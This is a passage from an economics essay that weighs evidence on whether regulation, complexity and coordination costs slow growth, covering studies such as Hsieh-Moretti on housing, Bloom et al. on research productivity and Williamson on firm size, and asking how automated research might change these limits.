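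However, Rotemberg and White (2017) take up an objection that Hsieh and Klenow had themselves raised, that bad record-keeping looks like misallocation. If a clerk leaves a zero off a plant's wage bill, the plant seems to earn a great deal per worker and to be far too small. The same mistake makes the plant seem technically efficient, so such errors could also produce Klenow's pattern about the best plants. The estimate depends on whether errors are more common in the Chinese and Indian records than in the American ones. Klenow finds that much of the spread persists from year to year, which is some evidence against random errors, though firms that misreport every year would produce the same persistence.

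The estimate also covers more than institutional friction, because plants' revenue per input differs when they have recently grown, can charge higher mark-ups, or have managers who misjudged demand. The estimate is best read as an upper range for the one-time gain that better rules and credit markets could achieve.

### Housing limits in productive cities

New York and the San Francisco Bay Area pay some of the highest wages in the United States but restrict new housing tightly, so people who would produce more there live elsewhere. *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2019) uses data on 220 metropolitan areas and a model of where people choose to live to estimate that these limits lowered American growth by 36 percent between 1964 and 2009. The estimate in an earlier version of the paper was more than 50 percent.

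The widely quoted 36 percent figure does not hold up. One warning sign was the article's estimate that relaxing the rules in three productive cities would raise GDP by 3.7 percent. If housing limits had cut an economy's growth by 36 percent, from 1.56 to 1 percent a year, its output after 45 years would have been about 28 percent higher without them. The two results may describe different experiments, but the gap between them is large. In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan noticed what he called a few large miscalculations in the article, which Hsieh and Moretti confirmed, as he recounts in Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*.

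Greaney (2026), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, a comment published in the same journal, tried to replicate the 3.7 percent gain, but the experiment lowered output instead. He traced the difference to errors in the code. He also found that the model's results depended on whether people were counted individually or in thousands, which should make no difference. After he changed the model to remove this problem, relaxing the rules did raise output, but only by a few hundredths of one percent, about a hundredth of the original figure.

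Hsieh disagrees. Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023) reports his argument that economy-wide effects make the unit irrelevant, and notes that this leaves the alleged coding errors unanswered. He made his case in a hostile referee report, reprinted in Bet On It's *Hsieh Replies to Greaney*, but the journal still published the comment.

The famous estimate that housing limits cut American growth by a third should therefore be dropped. But Greaney's near-zero estimate does not prove that the limits are harmless, because it also comes from one particular model. A rough calculation gives something in between. If 5 percent of workers moved to cities where each would produce 20 percent more, national output would rise by 1 percent, minus any losses from crowding. That gain would be worthwhile, though far smaller than the famous estimate.

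### A French rule at 50 employees

The studies discussed so far concern existing methods and who gets to use them. Friction that discourages invention could do more lasting damage, and France offers an unusually clean test of this because many of its labour regulations start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. A firm with 48 workers has a reason not to pursue a promising idea, since success would take it to the threshold.

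*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses patents to test whether firms behave this way. Its data cover 182,347 firms, according to Khodr's summary in *Regulation and Innovation*. When demand for a firm's products rises for reasons outside its control, the firm usually patents more, but firms just below the threshold respond much less. In the working-paper version, a growth model fitted to this pattern estimated that the rule lowers innovation in France by 5.4 percent and reduces welfare by as much as a 2.2 percent cut in everyone's consumption would. Four fifths of the welfare loss comes from firms innovating less, and the rest from firms staying small or never starting.

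The extra obligations discourage only small improvements. Firms still pursue breakthroughs, presumably because a big enough success makes up for the added burden. The loss to long-run growth is smaller if later inventions build mainly on breakthroughs. Aghion and colleagues note that they estimated only the costs, and that a society that values job security highly might still be better off with the obligations.

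In their model, constant inventive effort produces constant growth, so less innovation slows growth permanently. A 5.4 percent cut would reduce growth from 2 percent to about 1.9 percent, leaving output 5 percent lower after 50 years than it would otherwise have been. If β is 3, as the American research data suggest when λ is 1, the same cut in inventive effort leaves output about 1.8 percent lower in the long run, with growth unchanged. Both losses are modest for one rule, but a rich country has thousands of rules, and nobody knows whether their costs simply add up.

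### The total burden of regulation

To estimate the total burden of regulation, researchers need a measure of how much there is. Some use scores for how hard it is to open a business or dismiss a worker. These scores cover only a few areas of law, rely on expert opinion, and mostly record whether a rule exists rather than how much it costs to obey.

*Federal regulation and aggregate economic growth* (Dawson and Seater, 2013) counts the pages of the Code of Federal Regulations, the annual collection of all US federal rules in force. It estimates how output, TFP, capital and labour have moved with the page count since 1949, and finds substantial reductions in the growth of both output and TFP. The blog World Complex (2013) reports the paper's headline result as an average reduction of 2 percent a year.

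That figure is very hard to believe. Two extra points of growth a year between 1949 and 2005 would have tripled output by the end of the period. Output per person would have grown around 4 percent a year for half a century, in a country that was already the richest large economy and could not grow by catching up with others. Between 1870 and 1929, before the Code existed, US output per person grew less than 2 percent a year. If the absence of federal rules added 2 points to growth, growth in those decades should have been much faster.

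This is probably because the page count rises almost every year, so it correlates with anything else that changed steadily or got worse after 1949, including the slowdown in productivity after 1973. There is also no unregulated American economy to compare with the real one. Page counts are a poor measure of the cost of regulation too, since a one-line ban on building homes may cost billions, while 300 pages of tax exemptions may save firms money.

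*The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto, 2020) improves on studies of a single national series by comparing 22 industries between 1977 and 2012. It uses a database that counts binding words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited", and estimates from the text which industries each rule affects. The paper concludes that the build-up of regulation since 1980 cut growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year, and that the economy would have been roughly 25 percent larger by 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level.

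Comparing industries is an advance, but the result still needs a lot of caution. The measure counts "you must not sell without approval" the same as "you must print the date on the label". Regulators may write more rules for industries already in trouble, or after an accident that itself hurt sales. Workers and capital that leave a heavily regulated industry usually go elsewhere, so one industry's losses can overstate the loss to the country. GDP also leaves out most of the benefits of regulation, such as cleaner air and fewer deaths at work. The estimate is less than half of Dawson and Seater's, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on the method.

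### A century of steady growth

The strongest evidence against the view that institutional friction slows growth is that American growth barely changed while taxes and regulation expanded greatly. Federal, state and local taxes rose from about a tenth of GDP in 1929 to about three tenths in 2000. The Code of Federal Regulations grew from under 10,000 pages in 1950 to more than 180,000. Yet output per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year, and faster between 1950 and 1973, when taxes were already high.

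Some growth models predict otherwise. If capital never runs into diminishing returns, growth depends on how much people want to save, and in the simplest version it is

g = [(1 − τ) · r − ρ] / θ

where r is the return on capital, τ is the tax rate on it, ρ is how impatient people are, and θ is how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. With r at 8 percent, ρ at 3.2 percent and θ at 2, a 10 percent tax gives growth of 2 percent. Raising the tax to 30 percent cuts growth to 1.2 percent, permanently. Nothing like this shows up in American history.

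Nancy Stokey and Sergio Rebelo made this point about income taxes in *Growth Effects of Flat-Rate Taxes* (1995). Estimates at the time of how much tax reform could add to growth ranged from zero to eight percentage points. Stokey and Rebelo found that the effect is close to zero under realistic assumptions, and that the large rise in income taxes in the 1940s had no visible effect on the growth rate. In the same year, Jones extended the argument beyond taxes in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. Several things that should raise growth, including research, had also increased permanently, but the growth rate had not changed. Either such changes do not affect long-run growth, or their effects happened to cancel out.

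Growth in American output per person varies by about 2 percentage points from year to year, so its average over 30 years is uncertain by nearly 0.4 points. An effect below about 0.7 points a year could therefore easily go unnoticed, even if average growth looks steady. The table converts each estimated level effect to an annual rate by spreading it evenly over 30 years, and leaves estimates that are already growth rates unchanged.

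| Estimate | Size | Points of growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dawson and Seater, all US federal rules | growth rate | 2 |
| Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, rules since 1980 | growth rate | 0.8 |
| Hsieh and Klenow, Indian manufacturing | 40–60% | 1.1–1.6 |
| Hsieh and Klenow, Chinese manufacturing | 30–50% | 0.9–1.4 |
| Hsieh and Moretti, three US cities | 3.7% | 0.12 |
| Aghion and colleagues, French rule, if β is 3 | 1.8% | 0.06 |
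| Greaney, three US cities | about 0.04% | 0.001 |

An effect as large as the one Dawson and Seater estimate would be obvious in national growth figures within a few years, unless something else hid it. Coffey and colleagues' estimate of 0.8 percentage points a year is borderline. The costs of individual rules are far too small to see in these figures, so we can't conclude anything about them from their absence there.

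### Three ways to read the steady rate

Friction may lower the level of output without changing its long-run growth rate. This is the simplest reading, and it follows from a positive β, for which the evidence is fairly good. It also fits Latin America's stable position and the stable gaps between rich and poor countries. But a level effect still slows growth while it is taking place. The investment-cutting tax described earlier, which lowers output by about 11 percent, would reduce annual growth by 0.4 percentage points if the loss were spread over 30 years. American growth was fastest in the decades after taxes jumped, so either the level effects were small or something else was raising growth at the same time.

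Other forces could have hidden the effect of rising friction on growth, and some forces were certainly pushing growth up. Jones's growth accounting attributes more than half of growth since 1950 to rising schooling and a growing share of people in research, both partly funded by taxes. These might have lifted growth above 2 percent if friction had not been rising too. Some kinds of friction also fell, as employers and universities that had kept women and Black Americans out of skilled professions gradually let them in, which a count of regulatory pages misses. But this explanation requires the two sides to balance for a very long time. Other changes could quite believably have hidden a drag of 0.3 points, but it is not believable that they cancelled a drag of 2 points almost exactly, decade after decade.

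The remaining possibility is that the economy moves to its lower level so slowly that the transition can't be distinguished from a permanently lower growth rate. Suppose a new body of rules permanently halves research effort in an economy whose technology was growing at 2 percent. With λ at 1, technology growth drops to 1 percent at once and then gradually recovers. Recovering half the lost growth takes about 18 years if β is 3, 55 years if β is 1, and 275 years if β is 0.2.

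In rich countries, friction probably mainly lowers the level of output, and the loss takes decades to appear. The total loss is unknown but probably well above what any study of a single rule finds. Friction could also permanently reduce annual growth by a tenth or two of a percentage point. The national data cannot rule this out, but they give no particular reason to believe it.

### What would tell them apart

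The cleanest evidence would come from a large reform that a country makes suddenly and then leaves alone. If friction has a quick level effect, growth should jump for a decade or so and then return to its old rate. If the transition is slow, the extra growth should shrink gradually over half a century. If friction affects the growth rate itself, the extra growth should last. These patterns are hard to detect because growth is noisy. With annual swings of 2 points, it takes about 64 years of data to establish that growth has risen by half a point from a known baseline.

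Comparing places that share the same technology would show sooner whether rules have a level effect or a growth effect on output. If the output gap between strictly and loosely regulated regions, or between industries across several countries, stays constant, the rules have a level effect. If the gap keeps widening, the cause is either a growth effect or a long transition, and the rate at which the widening slows would help to separate them. These comparisons would miss the effect of rules that slow invention in the leading economies, because every country that uses those inventions would lose output and no gap would open between them.

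If rising schooling and a rising research share have been offsetting the drag from institutional friction, growth should fall below 2 percent as both level off, even without new rules. It should fall furthest where the drag is greatest. To test this properly, economists would need to measure these offsetting forces separately, instead of inferring their size from whatever is needed to make growth add up to 2 percent.

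Better measures of regulation would help. The hours and wages firms spend on compliance, the months projects wait for permits, and the number of projects firms abandon are all closer to the actual cost than counts of pages or of the word "shall". Separate estimates of λ and β would help too. Past trends give only their ratio, so economists would need a case where research effort changed sharply for reasons unrelated to its prospects, and several decades of data on what followed.

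## Whether complexity brings diminishing returns

Growth might slow even in a country with excellent laws if each improvement takes more resources than the one before. Many writers blame complexity for this, but they use the word for different things. It can mean the offices, rules and specialists that a society accumulates, the effort it takes to find a new idea, the number of steps a computer needs to solve a problem, or the variety of skills behind a country's exports. These have different causes, and automated research would affect them differently.

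### Offices, rules and specialists

The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter made the best-known argument about social complexity in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). It rests on four premises:

- Societies are organisations for solving problems, such as feeding a growing population or defending a border.
- They need energy to keep going, which for most of history meant food and muscle.
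- A more complex society costs more per person, because farmers have to feed the officials, soldiers and scribes.
- Added complexity pays well at first but eventually brings smaller and smaller benefits, because people try the cheap and effective solutions first.

Tainter concluded that a society far into diminishing returns on complexity uses nearly all its resources to maintain itself and has little in reserve for a bad harvest or an invasion. Its members also gain less from keeping it united. It may then break up quickly into smaller and simpler units, which he called collapse.

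Suppose a society gets a benefit of 20·√C from C units of administration, and each unit costs 1. At 100 units the benefit is 200 and the net gain is 100, which is the maximum. At 225 units the benefit has risen to 300 but the net gain has fallen to 75. At 400 units the net gain is zero, even though every added unit still brought some benefit.

In this example, a society that watched its costs would stop at 100 units, so diminishing returns alone would explain a ceiling but not a collapse. Tainter also had to explain why societies go past the best point and cannot turn back. He gave two reasons, that new problems keep arriving and that a state with rivals on its borders cannot safely shrink. Olson's interest groups are a third, since people who hold offices or profit from rules will fight to keep them.

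Tainter's main historical case was the western Roman Empire. Conquest paid for itself at first, and after seizing the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC, Rome stopped collecting its direct tax from citizens in Italy. Once expansion slowed under Augustus, the empire had to pay for its garrisons and officials mostly out of each year's harvest. Emperors met emergencies by putting less silver in the coins, which went from nearly pure to under 5 percent silver by the late 260s. Diocletian and Constantine restored order with a bigger army, more provinces and heavier taxes. In Tainter's account, this helped the empire last longer but exhausted the peasants who paid for it, and some of them abandoned their land. He thought that many people lost little when Germanic kings took over, and that they escaped a heavy tax burden.

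Critics have two good replies to Tainter. The eastern half of the empire had much the same laws, taxes and bureaucracy, and it lasted almost another thousand years, so complexity cannot have been enough to bring down the west. And *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), by the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins, uses archaeology to show that ordinary people lost a great deal, as good pottery and tiled roofs became rare in much of the west and even the cattle got smaller. Tainter also had no separate measure of the benefit from each new office, which makes it easy to infer falling returns from the collapse they are meant to explain.

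Tainter's theory is more useful as a warning about the burdens of complexity than as a forecast. The large rise in American taxes during the twentieth century did not visibly slow growth, perhaps because better technology let the same amount of administration achieve more. Tainter accepted that a new source of energy can raise the returns to complexity again, as fossil fuels did.

Automation would postpone this limit. If machines halved the cost of each unit of administration in the example, the best amount would rise from 100 units to 400 and the net gain would double to 200, ignoring any extra cost of coordinating a larger organisation. Each added unit would still bring less benefit than the last. Cheaper administration would remove one of the few restraints on adding rules, so a society might use the savings to add more than the best amount again.

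### How much harder ideas are to find

Tainter included research among the activities with falling returns because patents per scientist had dropped. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested the idea much more thoroughly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of people working to improve it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so that higher pay would not look like more research. Research productivity would stay constant if a fixed number of researchers could sustain constant growth.

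Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held for decades, but Bloom and colleagues calculate that keeping it going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole US economy, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has fallen, so research productivity is down by a factor of about 41. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes the study as saying that research productivity halves every 13 years, which means the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant. Crop yields and medicine show a similar pattern.

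Research productivity in computer chips fell 18-fold while transistor density grew about 35 percent a year for 43 years, an increase of more than three million times. With λ at 1, research productivity falls in proportion to A^β. Three million raised to the power 0.2 is about 20, close to the 18-fold fall, so β for chips is about 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell 41-fold while technology improved only a little more than threefold, which gives a β of about 3. Chips need far more researchers than they used to, but they are one of the fields where research productivity has fallen least for a given amount of progress.

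Some critics object to studying one technology at a time. Guzey and Rischel (2021), cited in an OECD review of this evidence, argue that progress comes mostly from creating new kinds of technology. For example, horses were hard to improve, so people invented cars. The objection is fair for the figures on chips or corn, but much less so for those on the whole economy, which include the gains from new industries and still show a steep fall in research productivity.

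Another objection is that Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures ideas separately by matching patents to Census records on all US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed flat, but patents per research dollar rose. They fell only among publicly traded companies, which account for a shrinking share of American patenting. A 10 percent increase in a firm's research spending brought about 2.6 percent more patents early in the period and about 4.8 percent more by 2016. The link between a firm's patents and its sales per worker did not weaken either. Other factors pulled growth down, especially after 2002.

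Fort and colleagues do not identify those factors. They mention that firms may benefit less from each other's ideas, and they list regulation and market structure among the things such models omit. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that markets have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity. If so, some of the measured β reflects institutional friction or weaker competition, which better policy could partly reverse.

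Rising patents per researcher do not show that β is zero, though. A patent adds to the stock of ideas, so patents correspond to dA/dt in the idea production function. With λ at 1, patents per researcher equal A^φ, which rises with the stock of ideas whenever β is below 1. If β is 0.5 and the stock quadruples, for example, each researcher produces twice as many patents but raises the stock by half as large a percentage. The patent evidence therefore points to a β below 1, rather than a β of 3, if patents are a good count of ideas. That assumption is very uncertain, because many useful ideas never become patents, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the kinds of work that firms patent changed a lot over those decades.

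Replacing human researchers with machines would not by itself change β, because good ideas would be just as scarce, but it would change how fast research effort could grow. If β is 3 and λ is 1, raising technology growth to 5 percent a year requires research effort to grow 15 percent a year, or double about every five years. A country cannot raise and educate scientists at that speed for long, but it might be able to build computers that fast. Whether machine research could grow fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and so make growth accelerate without end, depends heavily on β.

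### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that one reason research gets harder is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves less time for discovery, or specialise more narrowly, which makes them depend on teams. His records of US inventors fit this argument. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the age at which inventors got their first patent rose, their teams grew larger and they changed fields less often.

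Longer study explains only a small part of the fall in research productivity. The age at first invention rose by roughly 0.6 years per decade, which is 1.5 percent of a 40-year career. Research productivity falls by about 41 percent per decade if it halves every 13 years. If the burden of knowledge explains much of that fall, it must do so mainly through narrower expertise and the larger teams needed to make up for it. Team size grew by around a sixth per decade, a larger effect but still far too small to explain the whole fall.

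Automated researchers would come closer to removing this limit than any other limit in this area. A university has to teach every new physicist the same physics, whereas a developer can train a model once on the literature of every field and then run thousands of copies. Training would still cost more as knowledge grows, but that cost would be spread across all the copies.

For now people still check much of the work, and they need expertise to do so. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews studies from 2021 and 2024 in which AI helped drug discovery most at firms with enough in-house expertise to weed out false leads. Those studies predate the best current systems. People would still need this expertise unless machines could also judge which results are right and worth pursuing.

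### More combinations than anyone can test

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman took the opposite starting point in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, as when Edison combined his electric light with the idea of the gas network to design a network for electric lighting. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A stock of 100 ideas contains 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a hundred works, testing them all yields about 50 new ideas. The enlarged stock of 150 contains 6,225 untried pairs, which yield another 62, and the next two rounds yield about 112 and 300. From the third round on, the growth rate keeps rising.

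In Weitzman's view, this does not happen, because somebody has to test the combinations. If a society can test only 5,000 pairs per round, it gets 50 new ideas every time, however many pairs remain untested. The number of ideas then grows by 50 percent in the first round, 33 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third. To keep growing at a steady rate, the society has to spend more on testing as it gets richer. In his model, the economy eventually settles at a steady growth rate that depends on the share of income it devotes to developing ideas. This limits how fast output can grow, but output has no ceiling.

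The theory is hard to test because nobody can count the ideas or the pairs. It also assumes that a fixed share of combinations succeeds. If people try the promising ones first, the share falls over time and new ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues measure. Still, Weitzman's distinction between having ideas and working through them is useful for understanding automation, because the two require different things.

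Where testing is mostly calculation, machines could greatly relax the limit. AI systems can rank candidate molecules or materials before anyone makes them. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how AI can open new areas of research. A 2026 study by Hill and Stein, as described by Bazzichi and colleagues, found that research increased on proteins whose structures were previously unknown, relative to proteins with known structures. Where testing means growing a crop for a season or following patients for five years, faster thinking helps only with choosing what to test, which relaxes the limit but does not remove it.

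AI might also steer researchers towards nearby combinations. Bazzichi and colleagues cite an analysis of papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. More productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, so the tools probably did not cause all of the difference in output. The narrowing fits a worry that AI works best where data are plentiful.

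Competition could have the same effect. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, a firm innovates by combining ideas and chooses how distant those ideas are from each other. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger advances, and a firm profits from its innovation until a rival's replaces it. AI raises the odds of success, most of all for distant combinations, so firms with a little automation combine more distant ideas. But rivals also use AI, and faster innovation leaves each firm less time to recoup a risky investment. Beyond some level of automation, firms may turn to safer, smaller advances. Knowledge can still grow faster because these advances come more often, but its growth slows if they shrink fast enough. The paper shows this with algebra and a simulation but does not estimate where the turning point lies.

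### Problems that grow exponentially harder

In computer science, complexity describes how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Sorting a list of n names takes roughly n·log n steps, which is manageable for almost any list. Finding the shortest round trip through n cities is much harder. There are 181,440 possible trips through 10 cities and about 60 million billion through 20. Good algorithms avoid checking every trip, but no known method can guarantee the shortest one without taking exponentially long in the worst cases. Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard. Nearly all believe no fast general method exists, although nobody has proved it.

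Extra computing power brings much more progress on some problems than on others. In the table, a machine that can handle problems up to size 100 becomes a million times faster.

| Steps needed for size n | Largest problem afterwards |
|---|---|
| n² | 100,000 |
| n⁷, as in very accurate simulations of molecules | about 720 |
| 2ⁿ | 120 |

Some people infer from this that no machine could be much more capable than a person. The engineer Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that hard problems are so common in ordinary life that they would limit a superintelligent machine just as they limit people. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, sets out the full inference before attacking it. On this argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are hard in the technical sense and can be solved only at small sizes, so the best agent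 will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. It will then earn only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run, even if there are many such agents. AI will therefore have only small effects.

Gwern thinks the argument is logically valid but that almost every step in it is false. The theorems concern exact answers in the worst case, while people usually need only a good answer in a typical case. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible one, a difference too small to matter to a shipping company. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can find its way.

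He also argues that a small advantage can become a large one. The best chess program of 2016 had a rating of 3358, while the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, peaked at about 2882. With that gap, the program would score about 94 percent in single games and win a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time. Chess and Go are hard problems too, and machines beat people at both without solving either. A machine's owner can also improve its performance by adding computers, and theorems about how difficulty scales do not limit how many the owner can buy.

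This last argument works better for contests than for growth. A chess program only has to be better than its opponent, and a trader with a 1 percent edge gets rich mostly at other people's expense. But output depends on how much better the answers are in absolute terms. If an algorithm removes the last 2 percent of waste from shipping, the economy gets a one-time gain of 2 percent of its shipping costs. Small improvements add up to lasting growth only if each one makes the next easier to find, which depends on β.

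Some problems resist all of these workarounds. In a comment on Gwern's essay, lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, partly disagrees with him and gives chaotic systems as an example. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more accurately extends the forecast by less than a week. An automated economy might never predict such systems well, but it could still change the problem, for example by building greenhouses.

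The technology writer Ramez Naam applied the same reasoning to machines that improve themselves. He supposed that making a mind twice as capable takes four times the work. An AI with 2 units of ability could then design one with only √2 (about 1.41) units, roughly 70 percent of its own. Gwern replies that this decline makes no sense, since the AI could copy itself and get 100 percent. Naam also holds the amount of computing fixed.

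His assumption is easier to judge in terms of β. If λ is 1 and reaching technology level A takes total effort proportional to A^k, then β equals k, so work that rises with the square of ability means a β of 2. This is less than the 3 that Bloom and colleagues find for the American economy, which kept growing because research effort grew too. Exponential difficulty would slow growth far more, because β would rise without limit as technology advanced. Some research may get exponentially harder, but chips improved steadily for four decades with a β of 0.2, which suggests that this is not a general rule.

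Replacing human researchers with machines would not change this limit, because the same mathematics applies to brains and computers. But most work that matters to the economy seems to be far from it. In most fields, people have not come close to the best possible approximate solutions, and machines that got closer would produce more while staying within the limit.

### Economic complexity

Economists also use "economic complexity" to mean the range of a country's capabilities (its specialised skills, knowledge, equipment and institutions), which helps it grow. César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann introduced a measure of it in 2009. Nobody can list a country's capabilities directly, so they inferred them from exports. A country that exports many products, including some that few others can make, must have a wide range of capabilities. Richer countries score higher on this measure.

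The theory behind the measure explains why complex products are hard to start making. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) models output by multiplying together one term for each capability, so a single scarce capability lowers total output. In the simplest case, a good that depends fully on 10 capabilities, each 90 percent available, reaches 0.9^10, or 35 percent, of its potential output. A good that needs 20 reaches 12 percent. If the country raises every capability to 95 percent, output of the simpler good rises 1.7-fold and that of the more complex one almost threefold. Each improvement raises output more when the other capabilities are already in place, which is the opposite of Tainter's diminishing returns.

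Data on international trade and on local industries in the United States and Brazil broadly fit the model. Hidalgo and Stojkoski find that complex activities tend to grow faster in economies that are already complex. This helps to explain why poor countries struggle to catch up in advanced industries, but it doesn't explain why growth would slow in the most advanced countries. Causation between complexity and income also runs both ways, since rich countries can afford more education and equipment.

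If machines took over skilled work, a country short of chemists or engineers could rent the skills it lacked and enter industries now closed to it. The gain would mostly be catch-up, which is a level effect, though potentially a very large one. The catch-up would also be incomplete, because capabilities in this sense include refineries, courts and business customs, which a country cannot acquire as software.

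## Coordination costs in firms, markets and groups of AI agents

A country with every skill it needed would still have to combine them. Coordination cost is the time, error and conflict involved in getting many workers, firms or machines to act together. Economists use it to explain why firms stop growing and why people don't specialise more narrowly than they do. AI workers might have far lower coordination costs than people, or they might face the same costs in another form.

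### Why one firm does not make everything

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production, and why one big firm does not make everything if firms do it better. He answered that both methods have costs. Using the market means finding a supplier, learning the price and agreeing on a contract. An employer avoids most of that by telling an employee what to do, but every activity a firm adds leaves its managers less attention for the rest. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market. If dealing with an outside seat supplier costs a car maker $40,000 a year and managing its own seat workshop costs $30,000, it makes the seats. Once its managers are so stretched that another workshop would cost $50,000 in mistakes and delays, it buys from a supplier instead.

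Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, recalls that Coase wryly called his insight "a proposition that is clearly right". It is close to a tautology until somebody explains which management costs rise with size. That is hard to explain because, in principle, a firm could buy its supplier, leave it alone, and step in only when that helped. The merged firm would never do worse than the two separate ones, so it could keep buying firms until it owned the whole economy.

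According to the blog essay *More on Selective Intervention*, Williamson replied that no firm can limit itself in this way. The merger replaces the costs of using the market with political costs inside the firm. Once the supplier is a division, its manager has weaker market incentives and more reason to report selectively and to manipulate performance measures and the prices that divisions charge each other. Divisions also spend effort fighting over budgets.

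### Control lost between layers

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, had earlier described a cost that would remain even if everyone in the firm wanted the same thing. A large firm needs layers of managers, and messages change as they pass between them. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed on a story or a picture one after another. In one case, a drawing of an owl had become recognisably a cat after eighteen people copied it in turn.

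If a fraction p of a manager's intent survives each hand-off, the fraction that survives k hand-offs is p^k. With p at 90 percent, six hand-offs leave 0.9^6, or about 53 percent. If each manager supervises ten people, six hand-offs connect the top manager to a million production workers, and nearly half of what those workers do would not serve the top manager's aims.

The table applies his model to a hypothetical firm. A production worker earns $50,000 a year and would add $100,000 of value a year, after the cost of materials, if instructions arrived intact. Each manager earns 50% more than the people one layer below.

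| Hand-offs | Production workers | Intent that arrives | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | $14 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | $68 million |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | $23 million |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 53% | −$5.7 billion |

The best size is 10,000 workers, but it rises to ten billion, more than the world's population, if 95 percent of the intent survives each hand-off. The model gives a good reason why firms have a size limit, but it is nearly useless for predicting that limit.

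It probably also overstates the loss. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) defend the assumption that losses multiply, arguing that nobody further down can restore a garbled instruction. But experienced workers often recognise a silly order and ask about it. The abstract of *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* also reports that ties between people at the same level can limit the loss. Walmart employs around two million people and is profitable, so large firms evidently find ways to keep p high or to correct errors.

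### Specialisation against coordination

Coordination costs also limit how finely people divide their work. Adam Smith thought the size of the market set this limit, since a village cannot keep a heart surgeon busy. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), Becker and Murphy objected that any big city has many specialists with nearly identical skills. If market size were the limit, these specialists would divide the field further. Most paediatricians don't specialise in a single childhood disease because parents rarely know what is wrong and would have to take a sick child to several doctors.

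In their model, a team of n people splits a job into n equal parts, and each person gets better at a narrower part. A simple version is

output per member = H^γ · n^u − c · n^v

where H is general knowledge, c is the level of coordination costs, and v is larger than u, so that costs eventually outgrow the gains from specialising. The best team size is

n* = (u · H^γ / (v · c))^(1/(v−u))

For example, let u be 1/4, v be 1, H^γ be 32 and c be 1. Someone working alone produces 31 units. In a team of 16, the best size, each member produces 48. In a team of 100, coordination uses up nearly all the output, leaving about 1 unit per member. If coordination costs halve, the best size rises to 40 and output per member rises to about 60.

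In Becker and Murphy's model, a "team" can span many firms, such as a car maker and its suppliers, so cheap contracts and stable laws lower coordination costs. More knowledge also makes larger teams worthwhile, which is consistent with the growth of specialization in medicine. They estimate that no more than 15 percent of American physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 percent around 1990.

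Lower coordination costs can raise either the level of output or its growth rate, depending on the value of γ. People in the model save part of their output and turn it into more knowledge. In the example, if γ is below 3/4, each addition to knowledge raises output by less than the last. Growth eventually stops unless technology improves for some other reason, and lower coordination costs raise only the level of output. If γ is exactly 3/4, growth is steady, and lower coordination costs raise its rate permanently. If γ is above 3/4, growth accelerates. Becker and Murphy think γ is probably below 1, because people can absorb only so much knowledge, which leaves all three outcomes possible. They support the theory with examples like the paediatricians rather than estimates of these exponents.

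### Hayek's knowledge problem

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could coordinate a whole economy well without markets, because the necessary facts are scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers are about to move away, and a haulier knows which lorry is coming back half empty. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning its owner could not write it down, and much is out of date by the time a report arrives. Prices solve part of the problem, because when tin becomes scarce its price rises, and buyers use less of it without having to know why it is scarce.

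Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this case for local decisions. It can turn tacit knowledge into data that a head office can store and copy, and it lets the head office process much more data at once.

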